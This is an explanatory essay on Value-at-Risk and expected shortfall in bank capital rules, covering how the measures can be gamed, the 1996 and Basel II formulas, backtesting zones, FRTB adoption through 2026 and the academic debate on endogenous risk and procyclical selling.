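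The defence also assumes that the assets' extreme losses depend on each other in a fairly regular way, an assumption banks can seldom check. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues, 2014) calculates the worst possible total VaR for a bank that knows the distribution of every risk exactly but not how the risks depend on each other. For 60 risks of three types, at the 99.9% level, that total was two-thirds higher than the sum of the individual VaRs.

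### Lowering the number without lowering the risk

A trader can reduce VaR with options. For example, a bank holding the $100 million portfolio with Student-t returns, whose 99% VaR is $2.65 million, could buy an option that reimburses any loss above $2 million. To pay for it, the bank could sell about two options, each of which pays the buyer whatever the portfolio loses above $2.65 million. If each option costs its average payout, the sales cover the cost of the purchase.

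On days when the portfolio loses between $2 million and $2.65 million, the bank now loses only $2 million, so its VaR falls by a quarter. Above $2.65 million, the bank loses two dollars for each further dollar the portfolio loses. A day that would have cost $5 million now costs $6.7 million, and the 99% expected shortfall rises from $3.7 million to $4.1 million.

Danielsson described a trade of this kind in 2000. *Optimal Risk Management Using Options* (Ahn, Boudoukh and colleagues, 1999) had already shown how an institution can use options to make its VaR as small as possible, and he built on that work. He pointed out that the bank would be within its rights, because the rules controlled only one percentile. He admitted that his version assumed the bank knew the shape of its own tail, which it probably would not, but he thought a trade without that assumption would not be hard to design.

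*Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking* (Ju and Pearson, 1998) showed that traders can also exploit errors in the estimates. Because VaR is estimated from past data, a trader often knows which risks the system currently understates and can take more of them. Suppose 100 unrelated shares all have a true daily sigma of 1%, and the risk department estimates each share's sigma from 100 days of normally distributed returns. By chance, the lowest estimate will be around 0.82%, so a trader who puts everything into that share will report a VaR about 18% too low. An honest trader who wanted the safest share would make the same choice. Ju and Pearson found that VaR was too low on average under all three assumptions they tested about traders' motives, sometimes by a large margin, and suggested a way to correct for it.

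Counting exceptions only partly solves this. Under international rules, a bank's model passes without question if it has four or fewer exceptions in 250 days. An accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions and pass 89% of the time. Danielsson and Zhou calculated that a bank whose returns have a tail index of 4 could understate its VaR by about 5% and still pass as often. With an index of 2, which means fatter tails, their formula gives about 10%. So a bank that wants to understate its risk has a reason to choose positions with fatter tails.

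A bank can also lower its reported VaR by changing the model. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase approved a new VaR model that halved the reported risk of a portfolio of credit derivatives. These "London Whale" trades went on to lose billions of dollars. A US Senate report, which Embrechts and colleagues quote, concluded that the change "effectively masked the significant changes in the portfolio."

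A VaR limit may lead to larger losses even when an investor is not trying to hide anything. *Value-at-risk-based risk management* (2001) modeled investors under such a limit and found that they often take larger risky positions than investors without one, and lose more when losses occur. They have little reason to buy protection against the most extreme outcomes, because it costs money and does not help them meet the limit. The paper proposed limiting the expected loss instead.

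But a trader can get around a limit on expected shortfall too. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, modelled a trader who enjoys the gains but cares little about extreme losses, because someone else will bear them. In an idealised market where the trader can buy or sell any payoff, the limit does not restrain this trader at all.

A trader might sell a contract that pays the buyer $1 billion if an event with a 1-in-100,000 chance occurs. Averaged over the worst 2.5% of outcomes, the trader's loss is $400,000. If buyers will pay $400,000 for the contract, its measured expected shortfall is zero, and it stays at zero however many of these contracts the trader sells. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) traces this failure to the rule that doubling a position doubles its risk, one of the four properties of a coherent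 measure.

That price is 40 times the contract's average payout, and few buyers would pay it. Armstrong and Brigo accept that the outcome in actual markets would be less extreme than their mathematics implies. They recommend a limit that counts each further dollar of loss more heavily than the last. In the option trade above, expected shortfall at least did not fall when VaR did. Danielsson and Zhou thought this resistance to manipulation was the only reason to prefer it to VaR.

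### The case for keeping VaR

One of several replies from defenders of VaR was that the choice between measures may not affect decisions. Danielsson, though a critic of VaR, cited theoretical work showing that VaR and expected shortfall rank risky projects in the same order, provided that one portfolio is riskier than the other in a certain technical sense and the percentile is far enough into the tail. He wrote in 2000 that it was an open question whether 99% was far enough, but it clearly isn't for bonds with a 0.7% chance of default.

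Another reply was that subadditivity is not always desirable. If a subadditive rule lets two firms hold less capital after they merge, the expected amount by which losses exceed capital can rise. In *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?*, Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2008) proposed an extra condition to prevent this and found that VaR at a suitable confidence level met it at the lowest cost.

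The practical objections to expected shortfall were stronger. It averages the rarest observations, so it usually takes more data to estimate. Danielsson and Zhou showed that, at the same confidence level and with a tail index of 4, its estimation error has three times the variance of VaR's. In simulations with 300 days of data and an index of 2.5, nearly all estimates of 99% VaR fell between 0.61 and 2.46 times the true value. For expected shortfall, the range was 0.42 to 3.42.

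Expected shortfall is also harder to backtest than VaR. A supervisor can check VaR by counting the days when losses exceeded it, but to check a 99% expected shortfall over a year, the supervisor must compare the forecast average loss with the average of only two or three days' losses.

Comparing two rival models of expected shortfall raises a deeper difficulty. A supervisor can score 99% VaR forecasts by giving a model one penalty point for every dollar by which its forecast exceeded the day's loss, and 99 points for every dollar by which the loss exceeded its forecast. In the long run, the model that reports the true VaR gets the lowest penalty. Embrechts and colleagues cite a 2011 proof by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting that no such scoring rule exists for expected shortfall on its own.

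Daníelsson and colleagues gave these testing problems as a main reason why expected shortfall was still little used in 2005. Embrechts and colleagues nonetheless judged it the better measure whenever average losses are finite, because it makes risk managers consider how large a loss might be as well as how often it might happen.

### From proposal to rule

In 1999, Artzner and colleagues proposed measures of the average loss beyond VaR, and in 2001 other mathematicians refined the idea under the name expected shortfall. That May, academics responding to the Basel Committee's draft of a new accord wrote that the committee had "chosen poor quality measures of risk when better risk measures are available," but it kept VaR.

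After the crisis the Basel Committee changed its mind. In a May 2012 consultation paper, it acknowledged that VaR did not capture tail risk and asked what obstacles there would be to adopting expected shortfall. In October 2013 it proposed replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall in banks' internal models. The final version, part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), came out in January 2019. In March 2020 the committee's oversight body announced a start date of 1 January 2023, according to the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee.

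For an ordinary portfolio, the new measure is close to the old one. On the $100 million portfolio with normal returns, 97.5% expected shortfall is $2.34 million and 99% VaR is $2.33 million. With Student-t returns, the figures are $2.82 million and $2.65 million. The two measures differ more for unusual portfolios. The option trade above cut VaR by a quarter but leaves 97.5% expected shortfall unchanged, because it only shifts losses among the worst 2.5% of days. The trade would not reduce the bank's capital requirement, but the regulator would see no sign that the largest losses had grown. The committee also did not fix the testing problem, so supervisors still check the models by counting VaR exceptions.

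By late 2026 the FRTB rules were in force in only part of the world. Canada, Japan, China and Switzerland had adopted them by the start of 2025. But *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, a Risk.net report, found that only about a third of member jurisdictions had fully implemented the package of post-crisis standards, which includes FRTB, by 30 September 2025. In March 2026 central bank governors and supervisors said about 75% of them had implemented the outstanding standards or would do so shortly, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026).

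The largest markets were the slowest to adopt the new rules. US regulators had published a proposal, but Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported that it set no deadline, so US banks were still using the older rules based on VaR. The European Union had already postponed its version to January 2027. In June 2026 the European Commission announced a further three years of relief while it waited to see what the US and Britain would do (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026). The Commission called this a temporary adjustment. From 2027 to 2029, banks could apply a multiplier that cancels any increase in their required capital (MLex, *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission*, 2026). The European Parliament and member governments had up to six months to veto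 the plan, and by October the trade press was describing the relief as granted.

Even where the new rules apply, only banks that use their own models have to calculate expected shortfall for their regulator. The others follow a standardised method, in which the regulator sets the risk weights. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, reported that the EU's relief had done little to encourage banks to choose their own models. On 3 December 2026 the Commission was still working on its permanent version. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported that dealers were asking for more credit for diversification across asset classes.

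## Capital rules built on banks' own models, from 1996 to Basel II

The VaR rule that regulators are now replacing with expected shortfall dates from January 1996. Before it took effect, a bank's VaR was an internal figure that a manager who distrusted it could ignore. Afterwards, it determined how much capital the bank had to hold against its trading positions. In 2004 the Basel Committee extended a similar method to ordinary loans, and the US securities regulator let large investment banks use models too.

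### The 1996 formula

In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed to set every capital charge for market risk itself. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and two years later the Committee agreed, according to its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996). Banks could still choose the Committee's fixed charges. National regulators had until the end of 1997 to put the system into force. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency rule amending risk-based capital standards* (1996) brought it into US regulation in August 1996.

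A bank with an approved model had to calculate a ten-day 99% VaR every day, using at least a year of data. Its capital charge was

max(yesterday's VaR, k × average VaR over the last 60 trading days), with k at least 3.

Suppose yesterday's VaR was $150 million and the 60-day average is $100 million. The charge is three times the average, or $300 million, because that is more than yesterday's VaR. Yesterday's VaR would set the charge only if it were more than three times the average, so the charge moves slowly. If a bank's VaR has been $100 million for months and jumps to $150 million, the average rises by less than $1 million on the first day and the charge rises by $2.5 million.

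Banks also won a concession on diversification. The 1995 draft would have made them add up their VaRs for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities. The final rule let them use estimated correlations between these categories if the supervisor thought the estimates sound. A bank with a VaR of $80 million on interest rates and $60 million on shares would have had a total VaR of $140 million and a capital charge of $420 million under the draft. If its data showed no correlation between the two, the final rule gave a VaR of √(80² + 60²), or $100 million, and a charge of $300 million. The $120 million difference depended entirely on the correlation estimate, and such estimates tend to be wrong in a panic.

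The Committee was stricter about the risk that a single issuer defaults. Banks had given it little evidence that their models captured this risk for bonds, so a bank that modelled the risks specific to each security still had to hold capital equal to at least half the standard charge for them.

### Why regulators accepted the models

Under the 1988 accord, a bank held $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company, whether the company was financially strong or weak. A loan to a strong company might earn 0.5% more than the bank's borrowing cost, and a loan to a weak one 3% more. Each dollar of capital would then earn six times as much on the weak loan, so the bank had a reason to sell the strong loan and keep the weak one. Jorion called capital rules that ignore market risk "open invitations to regulatory arbitrage", meaning that banks can rearrange their business to hold less capital without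 taking less risk.

Capital rules based on banks' models were meant to remove that incentive by requiring more capital for riskier positions. The 1996 rule also required a bank to use its regulatory VaR in running its business, which made it harder to keep one model for the supervisor and another for the traders.

Jorion complained that critics of risk-sensitive rules offered no plausible alternative, but Danielsson did offer one. He suggested that if regulators wanted a minimum, a crude capital ratio might be the only workable kind, because models were too unreliable to set the weights. He also suggested market-based schemes, such as having banks insure one another. A crude ratio requires no modeling, but it brings back the incentive for banks to prefer weak borrowers. Banks could exploit the rules either side favored, and the two sides disagreed partly about which abuse would do more harm.

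### The multiplier of three

Many banks objected to the multiplier, and some argued that their models were precise enough without one. The Committee replied that prices often have fat tails, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, that VaR usually ignores trading during the day, that models cannot capture exceptional events, and that many models value complex instruments only roughly. The regulators thus acknowledged most of the weaknesses that critics later raised when they explained the rule, and they used the multiplier as a margin for error.

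For a bank whose model uses the normal curve, three times VaR is about 7 standard deviations. If ten-day returns really follow a Student-t curve with four degrees of freedom, losses will exceed that amount in about one ten-day period in 3,400, or once in 135 years. The multiplier therefore gave ample protection against using the wrong curve, but much less against an outdated estimate of the standard deviation. If the true standard deviation is twice the estimate, the same capital covers only 3.5 standard deviations, and losses will exceed it about once in ten years.

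The multiplier gave no protection against a risk that the model missed entirely. The bond in the previous section, with a 0.7% chance of default, had a 99% VaR of zero, so tripling the VaR still gave zero. That is why the separate charge for individual issuers mattered.

Danielsson considered the figure of three arbitrary, though he noted that others had justified it by the uncertainty in scaling one-day VaR to ten days. The Committee gave no calculation for the figure in its overview, saying only that it was "appropriate and reasonable".

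### Counting exceptions

Supervisors checked the models by counting exceptions over the latest 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) defines three zones. Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, where the multiplier stayed at 3. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier normally rose by 0.40 to 0.85. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier rose to 4 and the supervisor began an investigation. For a bank with a 60-day average VaR of $100 million, five exceptions would raise the capital requirement by $40 million and ten would raise it by $100 million.

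A year contains too few days for this test to tell good models from bad ones reliably. If exceptions are independent of each other, the Committee's figures give these chances of landing in each zone:

| Model's true exception rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

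A model with twice the permitted exception rate therefore had a 44% chance of passing without question. If returns are normally distributed, such a model understates VaR by about 12%.

The penalties still took away most of the gain from a low estimate. If a supervisor applied them mechanically, a bank with a 2% exception rate would have an average multiplier of about 3.32, against 3.05 for a bank with an accurate model. Its VaR would be 12% lower, so it would hold about 4% less capital, but it would also draw some scrutiny from its supervisor.

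A longer test would have been much better at telling accurate models from inaccurate ones. If a test covered 1,000 days and allowed up to 14 exceptions, an accurate model would fail about 8% of the time, and a model with exceptions on 2% of days would pass only about 10% of the time. But a supervisor would need four years of results, and the bank's portfolio and model would both have changed by then. The Committee acknowledged the weakness of its test and argued that a limited but clear standard was better than relying on judgement alone. In the yellow zone, it put the burden on the bank to show that its model was sound.

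The test had two other limits, unrelated to sample size. It used one-day VaR, while the capital charge used ten-day VaR, so nobody formally tested the number that set the capital. The Committee thought a ten-day comparison would mean little because trading banks change their positions so much in that time. The test also counted a loss just above VaR and a loss ten times VaR as one exception each, although the Committee told supervisors to worry more about very large exceptions.

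### What six banks' models forecast

Banks kept their daily forecasts confidential, so for several years outsiders could test VaR only on invented portfolios. The first direct evidence came from *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2001; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002). Berkowitz and O'Brien, a Federal Reserve Board economist, obtained daily trading results and one-day 99% VaR forecasts from six large US banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. To protect the banks' identities, they expressed each bank's figures in units of its own standard deviation.

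On average the forecasts were too high. The six banks had 16 exceptions in total, when accurate models would have produced about 36. At four banks the average VaR was from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss the bank actually exceeded on one day in a hundred. Critics had feared that banks would push their figures down to save capital, but the banks had not done so.

Berkowitz and O'Brien gave several reasons for the high VaR estimates. The banks left fee income out of their forecasts but counted it in their results, and some added up the VaRs of separate businesses without allowing for diversification. The backtest also penalized only low estimates. Jorion noted that the banks held far more capital than the rules required, so a high VaR may not have cost them much.

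Fourteen of the 16 exceptions fell between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt and while a large US hedge fund was close to collapse. Accurate models would have produced about four in those three months. One bank's worst daily loss was 14.2 standard deviations, ten times its average VaR for the period. Yet that bank had only three exceptions in more than two years, so it would have stayed in the green zone throughout.

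The economists then built a rival forecast using only each bank's past trading results, not its positions. This GARCH model gave a lower VaR than the bank's own model at five of the six banks, and its exceptions averaged about 1% of days. Its worst misses were about as large as those of the banks' models. It also adjusted faster. At four of the five banks with exceptions in the 1998 turmoil, its VaR rose by 80% to 250% over the previous quarter, while the banks' own VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%.

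The comparison was less one-sided than it sounds. The rival model's first 165 forecasts used data from the same days it was forecasting, and it had 20 exceptions in the three bad months, compared with the banks' 14. It also could not show a manager which positions to cut. But the comparison showed that detailed knowledge of tens of thousands of positions had not made the banks' forecasts any better. The regulation was part of the reason, because its requirement to use at least a year of data kept VaR from responding quickly.

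Manganelli, an economist at the European Central Bank, pointed out in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* (2001) that the supervisors' test had "zero power" against models that adapt too slowly, because it counts exceptions and ignores their timing. Manganelli proposed using two or three years of data and adding a test for clustering of exceptions.

### Basel II and the credit formula

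By then the Committee was planning to let banks use their own estimates for loans as well. It published proposals in January 2001, revised them in April 2003 and agreed the final accord, known as Basel II, in June 2004. The accord's three pillars were minimum capital rules, supervisory review and public disclosure.

Under the approach for banks with their own credit ratings, the bank estimated the chance that a borrower would default within a year (PD) and the share of the loan it would lose in a default (LGD). For a mortgage, the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the capital required per dollar lent as

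K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

N converts a number of sigmas into a probability on the normal curve, and G does the reverse. R is the correlation between borrowers, which the Committee fixed at 0.15 for mortgages. In the underlying model, each borrower's finances depend partly on the economy and partly on personal luck, both of which follow normal curves. The formula calculates how many borrowers would default in the economy's worst year in a thousand and requires enough capital to cover the losses beyond those of an average year. That capital equals a one-year VaR at the 99.9% level, less the expected loss.

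For a $200,000 mortgage with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 25%, G(0.01) is −2.33 and G(0.999) is 3.09. The fraction in the formula is then −1.23, and N gives a default rate of 11.0% in the terrible year. The bank would lose 25% of the defaulted amount, or 2.76% of the money lent. Subtracting the 0.25% it loses in an average year leaves a capital requirement of 2.51%, or $5,013, compared with $8,000 under the 1988 accord.

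The capital requirement depends heavily on the bank's estimates. The tables in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) imply that a PD of 0.5% would cut it to $3,118 and an LGD of 45% would raise it to $9,024. If house prices fell so far that a default cost half the loan, a default rate of 5.5% would use up the capital meant to cover a rate of 11%. The Committee knew that average losses understate losses in a slump, so it told banks to use an LGD suited to a downturn. But it let banks decide the size of the adjustment because their methods were still developing.

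Even the correlation, which the Committee set itself, came partly from banks' models. The Committee chose correlations that would roughly reproduce large banks' internal capital figures and supervisors' records of past losses.

The formula also assumed that every bank was well diversified. A bank with all its mortgages in one city held the same capital on each loan as a bank that lent across the country, and the Committee relied on supervisors to deal with the difference. The Committee chose the 99.9% level partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates and in the model itself, much as the multiplier of three included a margin for error. The corresponding figure of one year in a thousand is therefore not a measured frequency of bank failure.

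The Basel Committee (2003) planned to start the new system at the end of 2006. A bank using its own models could not let its capital requirement fall below 90% of the old one in the first year, or below 80% in the second. The European Union brought in its version from 2007, with the most advanced methods from 2008. US agencies issued their rules only in December 2007, and these took effect in April 2008, after the crisis had begun. Basel II's credit formula therefore did not set the capital of US banks in 2007, and their mortgages still came under rules derived from the 1988 accord.

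Their trading positions came under the 1996 rule, which Basel II kept, including its backtesting zones. The Basel Committee revised its *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) in November 2005 to add new rules on trading activities, but VaR remained the basis of the capital charge.

### Investment banks

In June 2004, the month the Committee agreed Basel II, the SEC adopted *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers*. US securities firms had to keep a minimum amount of liquid capital. When calculating their capital, they deducted a fixed percentage from the value of each type of holding in case its price fell. The new rule let certain large firms use mathematical models to calculate the deductions for market risk and for credit risk on derivatives.

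The programme was voluntary, and its conditions included extra reporting, early-warning requirements and a documented internal system of risk management, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale (2004). The change relaxed a rule but also allowed the SEC to supervise the parent companies of securities firms. It took effect in August 2004, and by December the SEC was ruling on an application from Merrill Lynch. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns also joined. By the time the crisis began, models helped to set the required capital of the five largest US investment banks as well as the large commercial banks.

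### The 2001 warning

On 31 May 2001, the deadline for comments on the Committee's January proposals, seven researchers, most of them at the London School of Economics, submitted the response quoted in the previous section. Daníelsson and colleagues granted that the plan went "a long way" towards fixing the old accord's main defects, and they welcomed capital ratios that reflected risk and a stronger role for supervisors. But they feared that the proposals as a whole would make crises more likely, and they ended their introduction with the words "Reconsider before it is too late."

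They made five main criticisms. Risk models treated market risk as independent of what banks did, when banks' own reactions to the models could make a crisis worse. VaR was a poor measure of risk, and better ones existed. The simpler approach to credit risk relied on credit rating agencies, which no one regulated and whose ratings conflicted. The proposed capital charge for operational risk, such as fraud and system failures, had neither adequate data nor a clear purpose. And the rules would push banks to lend too much in booms and too little in recessions.

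The response pointed out that loans to unrated companies would have carried a lower capital charge than loans to poorly rated ones, so a risky company could borrow more cheaply by staying unrated. Only 53% of the companies in Germany's main share index had ratings, compared with 94% of those in the S&P 500.

The criticism about booms and recessions applies to the mortgage formula. If a bank raises its PD from 1% to 2% in a recession, the capital on the $200,000 loan rises 56%, from $5,013 to $7,816, just when new capital is hardest to find. The researchers admitted that regulators could not easily offset this, because nobody forecasts recessions well.

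Their criticism of the 99% level was less persuasive. They argued that a loss expected two or three times a year has little to do with the collapse of a banking system. That is true of VaR itself, but they left out the multiplier of three. Their argument about staffing was stronger. Banks had hired teams of statisticians to build their models, and the researchers doubted that regulators in poorer countries could evaluate those models.

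The Committee does not appear to have published a direct reply. The final accord kept VaR for trading positions, extended it to loans, and kept both the credit ratings and the operational risk charge. It did soften the effect of recessions somewhat. According to the 2005 note, banks were to use average default rates for normal conditions, together with losses for a downturn, and to stress-test the results. The note does not connect these features to the academics' objections.

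In 2014 one of the seven, Paul Embrechts, published *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* with four co-authors. It described the criticisms of VaR as having been "early on brushed aside as being less relevant for practice". Embrechts was hardly a neutral judge, but he and his co-authors also credited the Committee's post-crisis proposals with remedying some of the faults that the 2001 response had identified.

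## Endogenous risk: when a risk estimate changes the risk

In May 2001, seven researchers wrote to the Basel Committee, and their leading criticism was that banks' reactions to risk models could make a crisis worse. Better data or a fatter-tailed distribution would not fix this problem, because it comes from people acting on the estimate.

Daníelsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, define endogenous risk as the risk from shocks that the financial system itself generates or amplifies. Exogenous risk comes from outside the system. Daníelsson (2003), in *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation*, points out that a forecast of rain may lead everyone to carry an umbrella, but it doesn't change the chance of rain. But if investors hear that markets have become riskier and sell to protect themselves, their selling makes markets riskier.

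Danielsson and Shin illustrated endogenous risk with the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames that began to wobble violently on its opening day in June 2000. People sway from side to side as they walk, and in a crowd these movements normally cancel out. But when the deck moved, everyone adjusted their footing at the same moment, which made it move more. In later tests, the wobble grew only slightly with up to 156 people on the bridge, but sharply when ten more joined.

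### From one shock to a round of selling

Suppose ten banks each hold $100 million of the same shares, which have a daily volatility of 1%. Each bank has a 99% VaR limit of $2.33 million and has used all of it. Bad news then raises volatility to 1.5%, so each bank's VaR rises to $3.5 million. To get back to its limit, each bank must sell a third of its shares. Together they have to sell $333 million at once, and none of them has room to buy.

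The selling moves prices too. Suppose every $100 million of sales adds 0.1 percentage points to sigma. The first round takes sigma to 1.83%, which cuts the permitted holding to $54.5 million and starts a second round. With sigma in percent, the ten banks can hold $1,000 million / σ between them, so the process ends where

σ = 1.5 + (1 − 1/σ), which gives σ = 2.

Each bank then holds $50 million. The news added half a percentage point to sigma, and the banks' reaction added another half.

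In a thinner market, where $100 million of sales adds 0.2 points, sigma would end at 2.78%. Even if the news raised sigma only from 1% to 1.01%, the selling would raise it to about 2%. Like the bridge, such a market looks steady until something small disturbs it.

This happens only if the banks hold similar positions. If five of the ten had bet against the shares, they would have to buy to shrink their positions, and the two groups could trade $167 million with each other without moving the price.

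The process also works in reverse. If sigma falls to 0.8%, the same limit lets each bank hold $125 million, so calm markets encourage buying, which can push prices up. Economists call a rule or habit procyclical if it enlarges booms and busts.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, one of the seven researchers, described a similar problem in 1974. Danielsson words Goodhart's law as "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." In 2000 Danielsson added a corollary: "A risk model breaks down when used for its intended purpose." Past prices mostly come from markets where some people were buying while others sold. If enough traders follow similar models, a shock makes them all sell, and past prices are no longer a guide to risk.

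The corollary is too strong as a general statement, since Danielsson himself accepted that the models worked in calm markets. In a revision dated September 2001, he changed the ending to "when used for regulatory purposes", which limited the claim to official rules and excluded a bank that uses VaR to limit its own traders. This may have been the wrong way to narrow it, because the best evidence against his argument concerns the rules.

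### October 1987 and October 1998

Danielsson's main historical example, the crash of October 1987, happened before banks had VaR-based capital rules. Many investors were then using portfolio insurance, which copies the protection of a put option (the right to sell at a set price) by trading shares or futures. The method requires selling after every fall in price. In an example from Jorion, an investor copies a one-year put on a $100 share by selling short 0.47 of a share, which means selling borrowed stock. If the price drops to $90, the investor has to sell another 0.15, bringing the total to 0.62.

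About 3% of the US share market was under formal portfolio insurance. From Wednesday 14 October to Friday 16 October, prices fell by about 10%. Danielsson and Shin, drawing on the Brady Commission report, say the insurers' formulas required $12 billion of sales in those three days, but the insurers sold only $4 billion. They still had a large amount to sell when the market opened on Monday, the day of the crash.

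How much of the 1987 crash portfolio insurance explains is still disputed. Jorion cites a 1988 study by Richard Roll, which found that share prices fell less, on average, in the five countries where investors used portfolio insurance than in 18 where they did not. Daníelsson replied that US prices lead the rest of the world, so selling that began in New York could have spread anywhere, and that daily data are too coarse to show which market moved first. Roll's comparison is evidence against portfolio insurance as the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence on whether portfolio insurance made the US fall worse.

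In 1998 the crowded trade was in currencies. Interest rates were much lower in Japan than in the United States, and many people expected the dollar to rise from about 130 yen to 150 or even 200. Banks, hedge funds and ordinary companies borrowed yen and bought dollar assets, hoping to gain from both the difference in interest rates and a rise in the dollar. Russia's default in August weakened the dollar, and in October the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days, according to Daníelsson and colleagues. Someone who had borrowed 131 million yen to buy $1 million now needed $1.17 million to repay the loan.

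Many of these investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. Others faced margin calls, or had hedges to unwind when their options lapsed. All of them had to sell dollars, and each sale brought the next investor closer to having to sell.

Both episodes show that similar strategies can make a fall much larger, but neither shows that VaR was responsible. Danielsson did blame VaR limits for part of the wider turmoil of 1998. He noted that the volatility of some assets had risen from 16 to 40, which would force a trader at a fixed limit to sell 60% of a position. He did not report how many traders had reached their limits.

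### Simulated markets

Researchers could not observe 1998 without VaR limits, so they compared simulated markets with and without them. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, used a general equilibrium model, in which prices result from trading rather than being assumed in advance. With a VaR constraint, prices were lower on average and more volatile. *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, a discussion paper on the same kind of simulation, also reported deeper and longer slumps with the constraint.

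Without a VaR rule, the investors least worried about risk buy from the more worried ones when prices fall. The rule restricts the least worried investors most, so it removes buyers just when they are needed. Daníelsson and colleagues argued in 2001 that such a rule could make a market collapse when it would otherwise have survived.

Risk limits also had a benefit in these models. Zigrand and Danielsson (2001), in *What happens when you regulate risk?*, concluded that the limits made one kind of systemic crisis less likely, but also made prices more volatile and trading harder. According to Daníelsson's later account of this work, the only way to ensure that sellers could always find buyers was to exempt some institutions from the limits. Hedge funds outside the rules would then be useful in a crisis, if they still had money.

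*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) describes a later model in which the effect depends on capital. Its financial institutions are indifferent to risk, but their VaR may not exceed their capital. When capital is plentiful, they absorb shocks, and volatility stays below the 40% a year that news alone would produce. As losses use up the capital, they have to sell, and volatility rises above 40%. Two unrelated assets begin to move together because the same institutions are selling both. Given the same sequence of news, prices rise further and then crash harder than in a market without these institutions.

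This model is only roughly calibrated, so it shows what could happen, not how large the effect was in any real market. It also assumes that the VaR limit applies continuously to every financial institution. Jorion replied that the official limit had worked nothing like that.

### Jorion's reply

Jorion doubted that markets had become less stable. US shares had 14 monthly losses of more than 5% in the 1970s, nine in the 1980s and five in the 1990s, when VaR spread. He also noted that selling into a falling market is much older than VaR. For example, an investor with $100 who borrows another $100 can buy $200 of shares. After a 20% fall, the shares are worth $160 and the investor's own stake is $60. To bring leverage back to 2, the investor must sell $40 of shares.

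Jorion's main argument was that the 1996 capital charge responded slowly to markets. The charge normally followed a 60-day average of VaR, and the previous day's VaR could set it only if VaR had jumped very sharply. That would take a one-day price move of 46.5 standard deviations with equal weights on the past 250 days, or 32.9 with the fastest weighting the rules allowed. He calculated the charge through 1998 on a fixed holding of US shares. It barely moved under two of his three methods. Under the third, historical simulation, it rose more but did not peak until the end of November, when the crisis was over.

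The charge also did not bind commercial banks, because they had spare capital, and it did not apply to investment banks or hedge funds. Banks' trading losses reduced their capital, which might have led them to sell, but Jorion pointed out that any rule tying positions to capital would have the same effect.

Finally, the vicious circle depends on banks holding similar positions. The daily trading results of the six large US banks that Berkowitz and O'Brien studied had an average correlation of only 0.12 between January 1998 and March 2000. Over longer periods the average was about twice as high, which Jorion still considered low.

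The argument about speed shows convincingly that the capital charge did not force banks to sell in 1998, and I know of no good answer to it. The correlation is weaker evidence because, as Daníelsson objected, it is an average over mostly ordinary days and is a poor guide to a crisis. Nearly all of these banks' exceptions fell in the same three months of 1998, which supports his objection.

### Trading limits

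A bank's internal limits can bind much sooner than its capital charge. A desk's limit applies to today's VaR, with no 60-day average, and spare capital elsewhere in the bank does not loosen it unless a manager agrees. How quickly it forces sales depends on the model. Suppose sigma has been 1% for years and the market then moves with a sigma of 3% for ten trading days:

| Constraint | Increase after ten days | Sales needed to comply |
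|---|---|---|
| Desk limit, RiskMetrics weighting | 117% | 54% of the position |
| Desk limit, equal weights over 250 days | 15% | 13% of the position |
| Capital charge, using the 250-day VaR | 1.4% | None, if the bank has spare capital |

The faster model forecasts better, but it also makes its users sell sooner. Jorion accepted this conflict and thought a stable capital charge should take priority over accuracy.

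The table does not show which kind of limit traders had in 1998. Banks with approved models had to use their regulatory VaR in running the business, so Jorion thought their internal figures were slow as well. Investment banks and hedge funds could use any weighting they liked.

The VaR figures that banks reported cannot settle the matter either, because a bank's VaR can stay steady whether it does nothing or sells a great deal. In the example of the ten banks, each bank's VaR is $2.33 million both before the shock and after it has sold half its shares. So although VaR changed only modestly at most of the six US banks in the turmoil of 1998, those banks may still have sold heavily. Finding out would require data on their positions, which banks keep secret.

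Senior officials mostly sided with Jorion. Roger Ferguson, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2002 that its examiners had found banks calculating VaR in very different ways, and that risk models were unlikely ever to be the main influence on what firms did. Daníelsson, who quotes him, called this the only tangible evidence for Jorion's side. Daníelsson had conceded in 2000 that banks' models differed, which made regulation less restrictive, but he wanted regulators to prove that their rules did no harm.

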